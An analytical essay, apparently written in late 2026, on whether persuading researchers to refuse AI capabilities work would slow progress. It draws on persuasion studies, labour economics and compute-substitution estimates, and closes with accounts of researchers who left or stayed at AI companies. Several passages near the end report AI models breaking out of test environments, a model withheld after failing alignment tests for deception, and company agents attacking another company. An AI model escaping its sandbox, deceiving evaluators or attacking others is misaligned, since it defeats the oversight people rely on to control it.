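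Only 87 people completed enough of the survey to be included here, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, Field could reliably have detected only a large effect. Respondents also spent less than five minutes reading, whereas Gates talked to people at length. These results suggest that a short article is unlikely to transform an expert's view, but we don't know whether a long conversation can. Field didn't contact people again, so we also don't know whether any change lasts.

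Another problem with public talks is that they attract people who are already convinced. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 per cent before the event. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers a similar question, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Speakers who want to reach sceptics would do better to speak at an ordinary departmental seminar.

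### A class about eating meat

Better evidence that teaching can change conduct comes from outside AI. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, reviewed the research in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* and found no sign that ethics teaching affected behaviour overall, but there were so few studies that it was hard to conclude anything. He then ran an experiment with two colleagues.

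Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article on the topic, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then checked anonymised records of what students bought with their university meal cards. According to Scientific American, the students didn't know about this, so they had no reason to change what they bought to impress the researchers.

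Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat's share of meal-card spending fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat ethics for roughly an hour. The researchers saw no rebound in the two months they monitored.

The same three researchers repeated the exercise with 730 students in three classes, half of whom also watched a video with footage from factory farms. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) reports that the students again bought less meat. A separate team, Jalil and colleagues, had found a similar effect in 2020. So there is decent evidence that a good argument and a discussion can change what some people do, even when nobody appears to be watching.

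Changing career plans is much harder than changing what to eat for lunch. A student who wants to eat less meat can choose pasta at the next counter for no extra cost, and can try again tomorrow after giving in today. A doctoral student who gives up capabilities work may need a new supervisor and will feel the loss of income years after the class. The meat researchers chose their subject partly because students' attitudes to it were unstable and the behaviour was easy to measure. Field's respondents had much firmer views about AI, and their beliefs tended to support one another.

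The choices in a researcher's training that are most like choosing lunch are small ones, such as the topic of a course project or which summer placement to apply for. Teaching may well influence these choices. They also matter more than they seem to at the time, because they can lead to a first specialism that is hard to leave later.

### Why agreement often leaves the work unchanged

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, largely agreed about the danger of AI but drew opposite conclusions about where to work. When Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, Hubinger posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that he stayed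 at the company.

Hubinger does safety research, so staying is at least consistent with trying to reduce the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a more direct example for capabilities work. Pachocki wrote that month that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd" to anyone who took in how serious the stakes were, and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but continued to lead research at a company in the race. The great majority of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 feared the automation of AI research, yet *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) observes that leading companies increasingly treat it as a top priority. The academic at the October event had university colleagues who expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but who "seem to live their lives as before".

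Pay is the most obvious reason, and the sums are large, but it can't be the whole explanation. Tenured professors could change topics without losing their salaries, and most haven't.

People also become attached to their work. Someone who has spent ten years making models more capable has friends, a reputation and a sense of skill that depend on this being a good thing to do. To accept the case against it, they would have to accept that some of their work may have done harm. AI researchers have also learned to distrust speculation about the future, because the field overpromised in earlier decades and lost funding and credibility in the slumps known as AI winters. A professor trained in that tradition may think it unscientific to refuse to do research because of a forecast.

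Researchers who believe that someone else would take their job if they quit can accept every argument about the danger and keep working with a clear conscience. They think they would be giving up a great deal and changing nothing. The belief can have this effect even if it is false. A pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed, like the one in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, could test how much the belief matters. Researchers who are held back mainly by it should be far more willing to sign such a pledge than to quit alone. The proposal adds that even a pledge that never took effect would be evidence that governments shouldn't rely on the industry to restrain itself.

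Motivated reasoning, in which people believe what it suits them to believe, is harder to demonstrate. In Field's survey, respondents who wanted human-level AI soon rated the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated the statement 1.8. Wanting AI soon may lead people to believe it can be turned off, but people who already believe that also have good reason to want AI soon. People who fear AI can be just as selective about evidence. Accusing researchers of bad faith based on these figures would be unfair and would probably make them less willing to listen.

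Scientists sometimes act on a new belief. Yoshua Bengio changed his mind and his research, and several biologists abandoned plans to create mirror life. But the biologists had no high salaries to give up, and they had spent months trying to refute the argument themselves, which is very different from reading a passage in a survey.

### An experiment that would measure it

An experiment on AI researchers could borrow the design of the meat study and add a longer follow-up. Suppose the organisers recruit first-year doctoral students who expect to do capabilities work. To avoid attracting only worried students, they pay everyone who takes part and describe the study as one about how researchers choose their topics. They then assign students at random to one of three groups:

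- a pair of seminars on research careers that don't discuss AI risk;
- a pair of seminars on the case for and against capabilities work, led by a machine-learning researcher and using technical readings;
- the same seminars on capabilities work, plus an introduction to a supervisor with a suitable opening and a year's money for changing topic.

The organisers would survey students' beliefs right after the seminars and again a year later. They could measure support for a slowdown by offering students a real public letter to sign. To measure conduct, assessors who didn't know which group a student was in would classify the student's papers and thesis topic after three years, and later their first job. The analysis would have to include students who skipped the seminars, since excluding them would reintroduce self-selection.

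Comparing the three groups would help separate the effect of persuasion from that of practical obstacles. If the seminars alone changed students' beliefs but only students with the extra help changed topic, funders should spend their money on making it easier to switch. If students in both seminar groups changed their minds but hardly any changed topic, identity or the belief that someone else would do the work anyway would be more likely explanations.

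The main drawback is size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

students, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who leave capabilities work without and with the treatment. If 10 per cent would have left anyway and the seminars raised this to 15 per cent, *n* would be about 680. Three groups would need some 2,040 students, or roughly two-thirds of all the new computing doctoral students that North American departments reported in 2025, most of whom don't work on frontier models. If the seminars raised the share to 20 per cent, about 590 students would be enough. Students in the same laboratory would also talk to one another, which would blur the difference between groups unless the organisers assigned whole departments, and that would take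 more students still.

A university could run a cheaper version within one term. It could assign the discussion groups of a large master's course in machine learning to different topics, as researchers did in the philosophy study on eating meat, and then count how many students in each group chose a capabilities project for their final assignment. Choosing a project is a small commitment, so a positive result wouldn't prove that the same discussion could change students' careers. But if it didn't even change their choice of project, there would be little reason to expect it to make them turn down a capabilities job.

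## How much would fewer new researchers slow AI?

If persuasion led one in ten of the people about to start capabilities work to refuse it, AI progress would slow by less than 10 per cent, because other people would take some of the jobs, newcomers are a small part of the workforce in any one year, and progress also depends on compute. Nobody has measured all of these effects well, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the delay and shows which assumptions matter most.

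### Who would fill the empty places

When candidates refuse jobs, employers raise pay to fill the vacancies. Higher pay attracts people who would have done something else, but it also leads employers to drop some of the posts. The size of each effect depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *e*, is the percentage by which the number of willing candidates grows when pay rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut their hiring for the same rise.

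If a share *s* of entrants refuses, each 1 per cent on pay closes *d* + *e* percentage points of the gap between posts and candidates. Pay therefore has to rise by *s* ÷ (*d* + *e*), and employers reduce their hiring by *d* times that amount:

fall in hiring = *s* × *d* ÷ (*d* + *e*)

If 10 per cent refuse, *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 1, pay rises by 6.7 per cent, which would take a $400,000 salary to $427,000. Other people replace two-thirds of those who refused, so hiring falls by 3.3 per cent. The higher pay also makes it a little harder for the next person to refuse.

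Nobody has a good estimate of either elasticity for capabilities researchers. Supply probably responds weakly at first, because a doctorate takes about five years, and more strongly later. Companies can shorten the wait by hiring physicists and software engineers, who need less training than a new undergraduate. Hiring would fall by 6.7 per cent if *e* were 0.25, but by only 1.1 per cent if it were 4.

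Demand may respond weakly too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that frontier companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year. A company growing that fast may just pay more. If *d* is close to zero, a boycott raises salaries and hardly reduces hiring.

When an applicant turns down a doctoral place, the department can fill it without raising the stipend because it has so many other applicants. But if the department closes the place, one fewer researcher is trained, unless another university expands.

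### Researchers and compute

Economists use a production function to describe how much output each combination of inputs yields. In AI research, the inputs are researchers and the compute they use to test their ideas. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. If researchers and compute are substitutes, a company that loses researchers could make up for it by running more experiments. If they are complements, some of its chips will sit idle because it has too few ideas worth testing.

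Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true. They wanted to know whether AI could speed up its own development without extra compute, but the answer matters here as well. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they could look at how far companies shifted towards it. Their basic equation was

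ln(*K* ÷ *L*) = constant + *σ* ln(*w* ÷ *r*)

where *K* is research compute, *L* is staff, *w* is pay and *r* is the price of compute. The number they wanted was *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. A value above 1 means substitutes, and a value below 1 means complements.

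They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. At that value, the 6.7 per cent pay rise in the example would lead companies to use about 17 per cent more compute per researcher.

They then tried a second version that measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, which meant adding the size of training runs to the equation. They did this because a realistic experiment needs more compute as models grow, so a company can buy more compute and still be unable to run more experiments. This time *σ* was −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the two inputs strict complements.

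So the two versions produced opposite results from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version, but if it had been correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. The data are also rough, because headcounts include people who don't do research and many salaries come from job postings. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not distort either result, but a ratio that changed over time could have distorted both.

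Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the 2025 findings inconclusive. The 2026 review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence as mixed on whether limited compute would hold back AI research.

The dispute matters less for a small loss of researchers, though. If a company spends its money efficiently, the last dollar it spends on researchers buys as much progress as the last dollar it spends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that a 1 per cent change in the number of researchers then changes research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by researchers' share of total spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so losing 1 per cent of researchers would reduce research effort by about a third of 1 per cent, whether or not compute could replace a large number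 of them.

Forecasters often give researchers somewhat more weight. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes labour and experimental compute are about equally important, so software progress varies with the square root of labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which a 1 per cent change in labour changes software progress by 0.55 per cent. Both values are modelling choices, not measurements.

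### From refusals to days

Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities research, 1,500 join and 1,500 leave each year, and nothing else changes. If a tenth of the newcomers, 150 people a year, refuse to join and others replace 100 of them, the workforce is about 50 people short in the first year, 100 in the second and 150 in the third. The average shortfall is 100 people, or 1 per cent of the workforce. If progress varies with the square root of the number of researchers, it slows by 0.5 per cent, a delay of between five and six days over three years.

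The campaign would have persuaded 450 people to give up capabilities work, and each of them would have delayed AI progress by about 18 minutes. Every input is an assumption, so the table shows the effect of changing each one separately. The total of 10,000 affects the result only through the ratio of newcomers to existing staff.

| Assumption changed | Average shortfall | Delay over three years |
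|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5–6 days |
| Half of newcomers refuse, not a tenth | 6.2% | 34 days |
| Nobody replaces those who refuse | 3.0% | 17 days |
| Replacements are easy to find (*e* = 4) | 0.3% | 2 days |
| Researchers have a third of the weight, not half | 1.0% | 4 days |
| The workforce doubles every year | 1.9% | 11 days |
| Better software causes only half of AI progress | 1.0% | 3 days |
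| Those who refuse are starting a five-year doctorate | 0% | None |

The row for half of newcomers uses an exact version of the replacement formula, since the simple one works only for small changes. Even if half of newcomers refused and nobody replaced any of them, the delay would be just under three months. A longer boycott wouldn't help much either, because under the original assumptions the shortfall can never exceed 3.3 per cent of the workforce, which would delay AI by at most about six days a year.

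Faster staff growth raises the estimate because newcomers soon make up most of the workforce. But it also makes the loss look small to an employer. A company that doubles or triples its staff each year and has 3.3 per cent fewer researchers than it wanted is only about eleven to eighteen days behind its hiring plan.

The square-root rule may also exaggerate the long-run effect. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so if fewer people look this year, more easy ones are left for next year. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 per cent for three areas of AI research.

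If the workforce were permanently 3.3 per cent smaller and researchers supplied a third of the effort, total effort would fall by 1.1 per cent, and algorithms would end up about 1.1 per cent less efficient than otherwise. A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, AI would be four days behind, or seven with the highest of those estimates, and the gap would stop growing. This model is quite different from the square-root rule, but it also gives a delay of days.

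### If a few people matter most

Supporters of a boycott can reply that averages are misleading because researchers aren't interchangeable. Larsen and colleagues made this point about safety researchers, and the best capabilities researchers may stand out from their peers just as much.

If 100 of the 10,000 researchers do half of the useful work, each of them is worth 99 of the others. If ten of those 100 left at the start and nobody could replace them, research labour would fall by 5 per cent and progress by 2.5 per cent. The delay over three years would be about four weeks, five times the delay from the 450 people in the first calculation.

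The delay depends heavily on how good the next-best people are. If the replacements did 80 per cent as well as the ten who left, the delay would be back to between five and six days. A company can also give a departing star's compute to its best remaining researchers. But money can't quickly create more people with rare judgement about which experiments to run, so these researchers may be much harder to replace than the simple formula implies.

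The bigger difficulty for anyone working through universities is that nobody knows in advance which students will become exceptional researchers. A campaign aimed at students would presumably persuade future stars at about the same rate as everyone else. If one in ten future stars refused to work on AI capabilities and nobody could replace them, while the other newcomers behaved as before, the delay would be about eleven days. This is twice the original estimate, but far less than the delay the ten established stars could cause.

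Someone who accepts this argument should spend less time persuading first-year students and more time persuading the few dozen people that companies are competing to hire. These people have the most to give up, but Amodei's account of recruits suggests that they can influence an employer's conduct as well as its output.

### How much of the research AI already does

An employer can now give some of a missing researcher's work to an AI system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23 per cent in March.

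The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of jobs that involved writing code to run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development. The 46 per cent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so AI's share of all research is presumably lower. But the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is more than the salary in the earlier example.

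*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

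The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

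Tadepalli thinks AI caused less than half of the speed-up. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more compute for their experiments, and that compute would explain much of the speed-up. This is hardly better for campaigners, because it means compute matters more than METR's figure suggests. Tadepalli concludes that it favours rules restricting the compute companies use for research.

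Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher if overall progress has doubled. Better software is only one source of progress, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. By the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much labour. The easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra adds that a tenfold speed-up helps much more than having ten times as many people, and that Anthropic probably couldn't have matched it with any number of new hires.

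When AI contributes to research, the effect of a refusal depends on how people and AI work together. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, losing 1 per cent of the researchers still removes 1 per cent of the labour, and the delay over three years is still between five and six days. If AI systems work alongside people as extra researchers, and people supply only a tenth of the labour, losing 1 per cent of the people removes 0.1 per cent of the labour, and the delay is about 13 hours.

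*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a situation between these two. Research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one can't fully make up for neglecting another. People have to do a share of the tasks, but that share shrinks as AI improves. While some tasks still need people, a shortage of people could hold up everything else, and a refusal could matter more than it does now. The model leaves out shortages of compute, which could hold up research before a shortage of people did.

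New graduates seem the least likely to be that bottleneck. Agents do best on short, well-specified tasks, which supervisors have traditionally given to junior staff. A company that automates these tasks may want fewer beginners anyway. Choosing which problems to work on takes longer to learn, and the people who can do it well already have jobs.

Faster progress also leaves less time for refusals to add up. If a dangerous capability were one year away instead of three, the workforce would be only 50 people short when it arrived, and the delay would be less than a day. Cotra's simple extrapolation of METR's result puts superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues were more cautious in September, before METR published its assessment. They calculated that AI would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on a capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more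 productive. The actual figure had been around 9 per cent since coding agents launched, though it was rising.

### Compared with delaying a training run

In the November essay that described those recruits, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks that figure is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

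Lifland also considered waiting periods, during which a company may not use a newly trained model for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. Limiting compute could cause a larger delay. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the 2022 case for buying time, and Romeo Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies devote no more than 15 per cent of their compute to capabilities research.

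| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of newcomers refuse for three years | AI progress in general | 5–6 days | Worked example |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
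| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion | One year | Larsen and Dean |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The first comes from a few lines of arithmetic and the others from forecasters' models, which cover different milestones and are also very uncertain. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and Larsen and Dean are promoting their own proposal. But this isn't enough to explain such large differences. A boycott that persuaded 450 people might achieve about twice as much as one company postponing one training run, and about a sixty-fifth as much as the cap on compute.

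A cap on compute would slow AI more than having fewer new researchers, because it would apply to everyone's research at once, including the work that AI systems do. A company can replace a researcher who refuses to work on AI capabilities, but it can't get past a compute cap by hiring.

### Ideas from universities

A single published idea can help every company, and a doctoral student may be the one who has it. The arithmetic so far leaves this out because it treats each researcher's work as a small addition to the total. For example, the Stanford doctoral student Tri Dao was the lead author of FlashAttention, a 2022 method that reorganises a slow step in language models so that chips spend less time moving data. Companies soon adopted it widely.

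If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, an idea that saves another 10 per cent is equivalent to about five weeks of ordinary progress. The hypothetical student who wants to halve the compute needed for training would contribute more than seven months of progress if the method worked on the largest models. The difference between these figures and the 18 minutes for an average refusal is a strong reason to care about what doctoral students work on. It also suggests that redirecting a few projects on efficient training should matter more to a department than reducing its intake.

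Most such projects fail, however, or work only on small models, and the important ones are easy to identify afterwards. When an idea does work, other groups are often close to finding it. If one of them publishes it three months later, companies can adopt it then and make up most of the lost ground. AI systems now find such improvements too. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent, a gain of about three days at the same pace. An idea that nobody else would have had for years could justify a refusal by itself, but neither the student nor the department can tell beforehand which idea that is.

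### Norms and regulation

A boycott could also influence governments. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, now 1,386 people, worry about competitive pressure. Students who refuse jobs don't remove that pressure, but a law that applied to every company could. Legislators may find it easier to pass such a law if many of the people who understand the technology best are visibly unwilling to advance it. The physicists who refused Star Wars money hoped to influence Congress in the same way.

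The political effect wouldn't have to be large to outweigh the direct one. If a cap on compute would delay dangerous AI by a year, raising the chance of a cap by 1.5 percentage points would delay it by five to six days on average, the same as in the worked example. Raising the chance by 10 points would delay it by more than a month on average.

Nobody has estimated how much a boycott would change those chances, and it could lower them if legislators came to see the campaigners as cranks. If the main benefit of a boycott is political, the number of researchers who leave the field matters less than who they are, how publicly they refuse, and whether they ask for something a legislature can enact. Five hundred students who quietly chose other careers would have almost no political effect, but they could have some if they published their names alongside a demand for a limit on compute, even if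 companies filled all their places.

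## Does it help if cautious people stay out of the field?

A campaign against capabilities work will mostly persuade people who already worry about AI, because they are the ones who come to the talks and they need the least convincing. If employers then hire others for the jobs these people turn down, the campaign will change who does AI research more than how many people do it, and the field could become less careful.

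### How the mix of researchers changes

Suppose 1,000 people enter AI research each year and 20 per cent of them are cautious, meaning that they would speak up against a reckless decision. A campaign persuades half of these 200 people to stay away and has no effect on the other 800. Employers fill the 100 empty places with other people, 20 per cent of whom are cautious. The intake is still 1,000, but only 120 of them, or 12 per cent, are cautious.

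If *c* is the cautious share at the start and *f* is the fraction of cautious people who leave, then

new cautious share = *c* × (1 − *f* + *fc*)

If the replacements hear the same campaign and half of the cautious ones refuse, the cautious share falls slightly further, to 11.1 per cent. A campaign that persuaded careless and cautious people equally well would leave the share at 20 per cent. The share changes more slowly in the whole workforce than in the intake. If 1,500 of 10,000 researchers leave and are replaced each year, it would fall from 20 to about 17 per cent after three years.

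The effect of cautious people staying out of the field depends on what they could do at work. If their share of researchers falls from 20 to 12 per cent, the chance that a randomly chosen team of ten has no cautious member rises from 11 to 28 per cent. That increase is serious if one person can prevent a disaster by insisting on another test. If the team decides by majority, cautious people would win less than 1 per cent of the time at either share, so their absence would hardly matter.

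### The case for leaving

The best-known appeal to leave the field is an open letter that Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, addressed in October to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (Bengio, 2026). He begins by admitting that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix before it came. Bengio calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". He stopped only when ChatGPT came out and he saw how far the field had advanced.

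Bengio's confession is relevant to whether a cautious person can stay cautious inside a company. He spent those decades mainly as an academic, and attachment to the work was enough to mislead him. An employee with the same attachment and a large shareholding has more motive to believe that everything will be fine. This is one man's recollection of his own thinking, but scientists of his standing rarely describe the process so plainly.

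Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay. He grants that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claim that each company must win the race because only it will behave morally. He is also recruiting for LawZero, which he writes lacks time "and people like you", so a researcher who took his advice might well keep building advanced AI for an employer with no shareholders.

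Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Bengio quotes, had spent three years researching how to train models, so his departure took someone out of capabilities work. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

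Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up, but expected that the pressure to race would lead to skipped steps in oversight. He had been there four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes him more believable, but four months is a short time to judge how a company makes decisions.

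Zarkesh (2026), a longer-serving employee, reached a similar view. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research, rising to lead an internal infrastructure team, and quitting in the summer of 2026. Zarkesh believes that the company selects for altruistic people and that its chief executive cares deeply about the world, but argues that this is part of the problem, because staff who think their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can justify compromising on safety to do so. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

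The worked example assumes that cautious people restrain their employer. If Zarkesh is right, their caution may instead have become a motive for Anthropic to go faster, so a company with 12 per cent cautious staff would not necessarily be more dangerous than one with 20 per cent.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 but stayed in safety work, soon announcing a move to METR, the independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who felt that if they stopped, "less conscientious people" would take their place, and if they carried on, they might take part in enormous harm. Benton's answer is to change the companies' incentives from outside. Benton thinks politicians won't find the will to restrain AI as long as nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, where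 a company could even lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Benton therefore wants companies to report accidents and near misses and to submit to independent checks.

In one respect, less is lost with this kind of departure than with Coxon's, because Benton will still use the same skills to examine the same kinds of model. But METR needs companies to give it access, and they can still limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's November report.

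### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith went in the opposite direction a year earlier, when he left Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic. He had written about the risks of advanced AI from a distance for years, and wanted to learn what it would take to put his ideas into practice. He also thought a frontier company could do some useful things that others couldn't do, or couldn't do nearly as well. It can study alignment on the strongest models, publish evidence of alarming behaviour, set an example of good practice, and argue for regulation or a pause with the authority of a company that builds the technology.

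Carlsmith responds to people who think that anyone who wants restraint in AI development should work for it from outside. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but says that any pause is partly meant to buy time for safety research, and somebody has to do that research.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he'd like to be. Even if it did more harm, he argues, a particular person's work there could still be worth doing. By default, he says, employees should expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so their particular work has to do enough good to outweigh that. A researcher who tests models for deception might meet that standard. It would be much harder to meet for someone who joins a pretraining team and hopes to influence colleagues through conversation.

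Carlsmith concedes so much that one reader called his essay a full justification for not working at Anthropic. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that destruction. He thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. The only defence of building it that he finds viable is that someone else might build it anyway.

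He also acknowledges that the job might affect what he writes and believes. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, but he expects informal pressure too. His colleagues might gradually change his views, and shares in the company could make him reluctant to harm its business. He admits that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety, and that he is adding to the concentration. In a footnote, he says he is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. This may be his most important concession, because those are the decisions for which the world would most need cautious insiders.

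Two other Anthropic employees have shown that people can stay and still speak out. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, and Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, as adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled engineer. But Marks's remark weakens the case for keeping cautious people inside. If the most senior people are the most worried and the race continues anyway, a shortage of worried people can't be its main cause.

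This debate rests on a disagreement about how much individuals can influence what companies do. If competition determines companies' decisions, losing cautious staff does little damage, but cautious staff also can't achieve much by staying. If individuals can change important decisions, both the selection problem and the case for joining are serious. It is inconsistent to claim both that a cautious researcher would be powerless inside a company and that the company becomes much more dangerous when that researcher leaves.

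### Has either choice changed a decision?

Cautious insiders may well have helped in at least one case. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Someone at the company had to design those tests, run them and report an unwelcome result. But a company also has commercial reasons not to sell a deceptive product. The tests changed that release but didn't end the race, and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

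The effect of the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to judge. Fortune's reporter thought the employees' concerns were part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer (Nolan). Both companies were also investigating models that had broken out of test environments, which would have been enough reason to pause. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. The employees did influence how people talk. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", 394 of her colleagues signed the statement, and by September Anthropic's chief executive had used the word in the title of an essay.

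In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as they used to. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Whichever account is right, people inside a company have influence only as long as their employer lets them keep it. But cautious insiders can help while they are there. Before the dismissals, Korbak was METR's technical contact when it investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which made that outside check easier to carry out.

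Coxon's resignation had the largest visible effect of any departure. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Within days, the heads of the main AI companies were calling for slower AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged after the resignation and that those calls increased it further.

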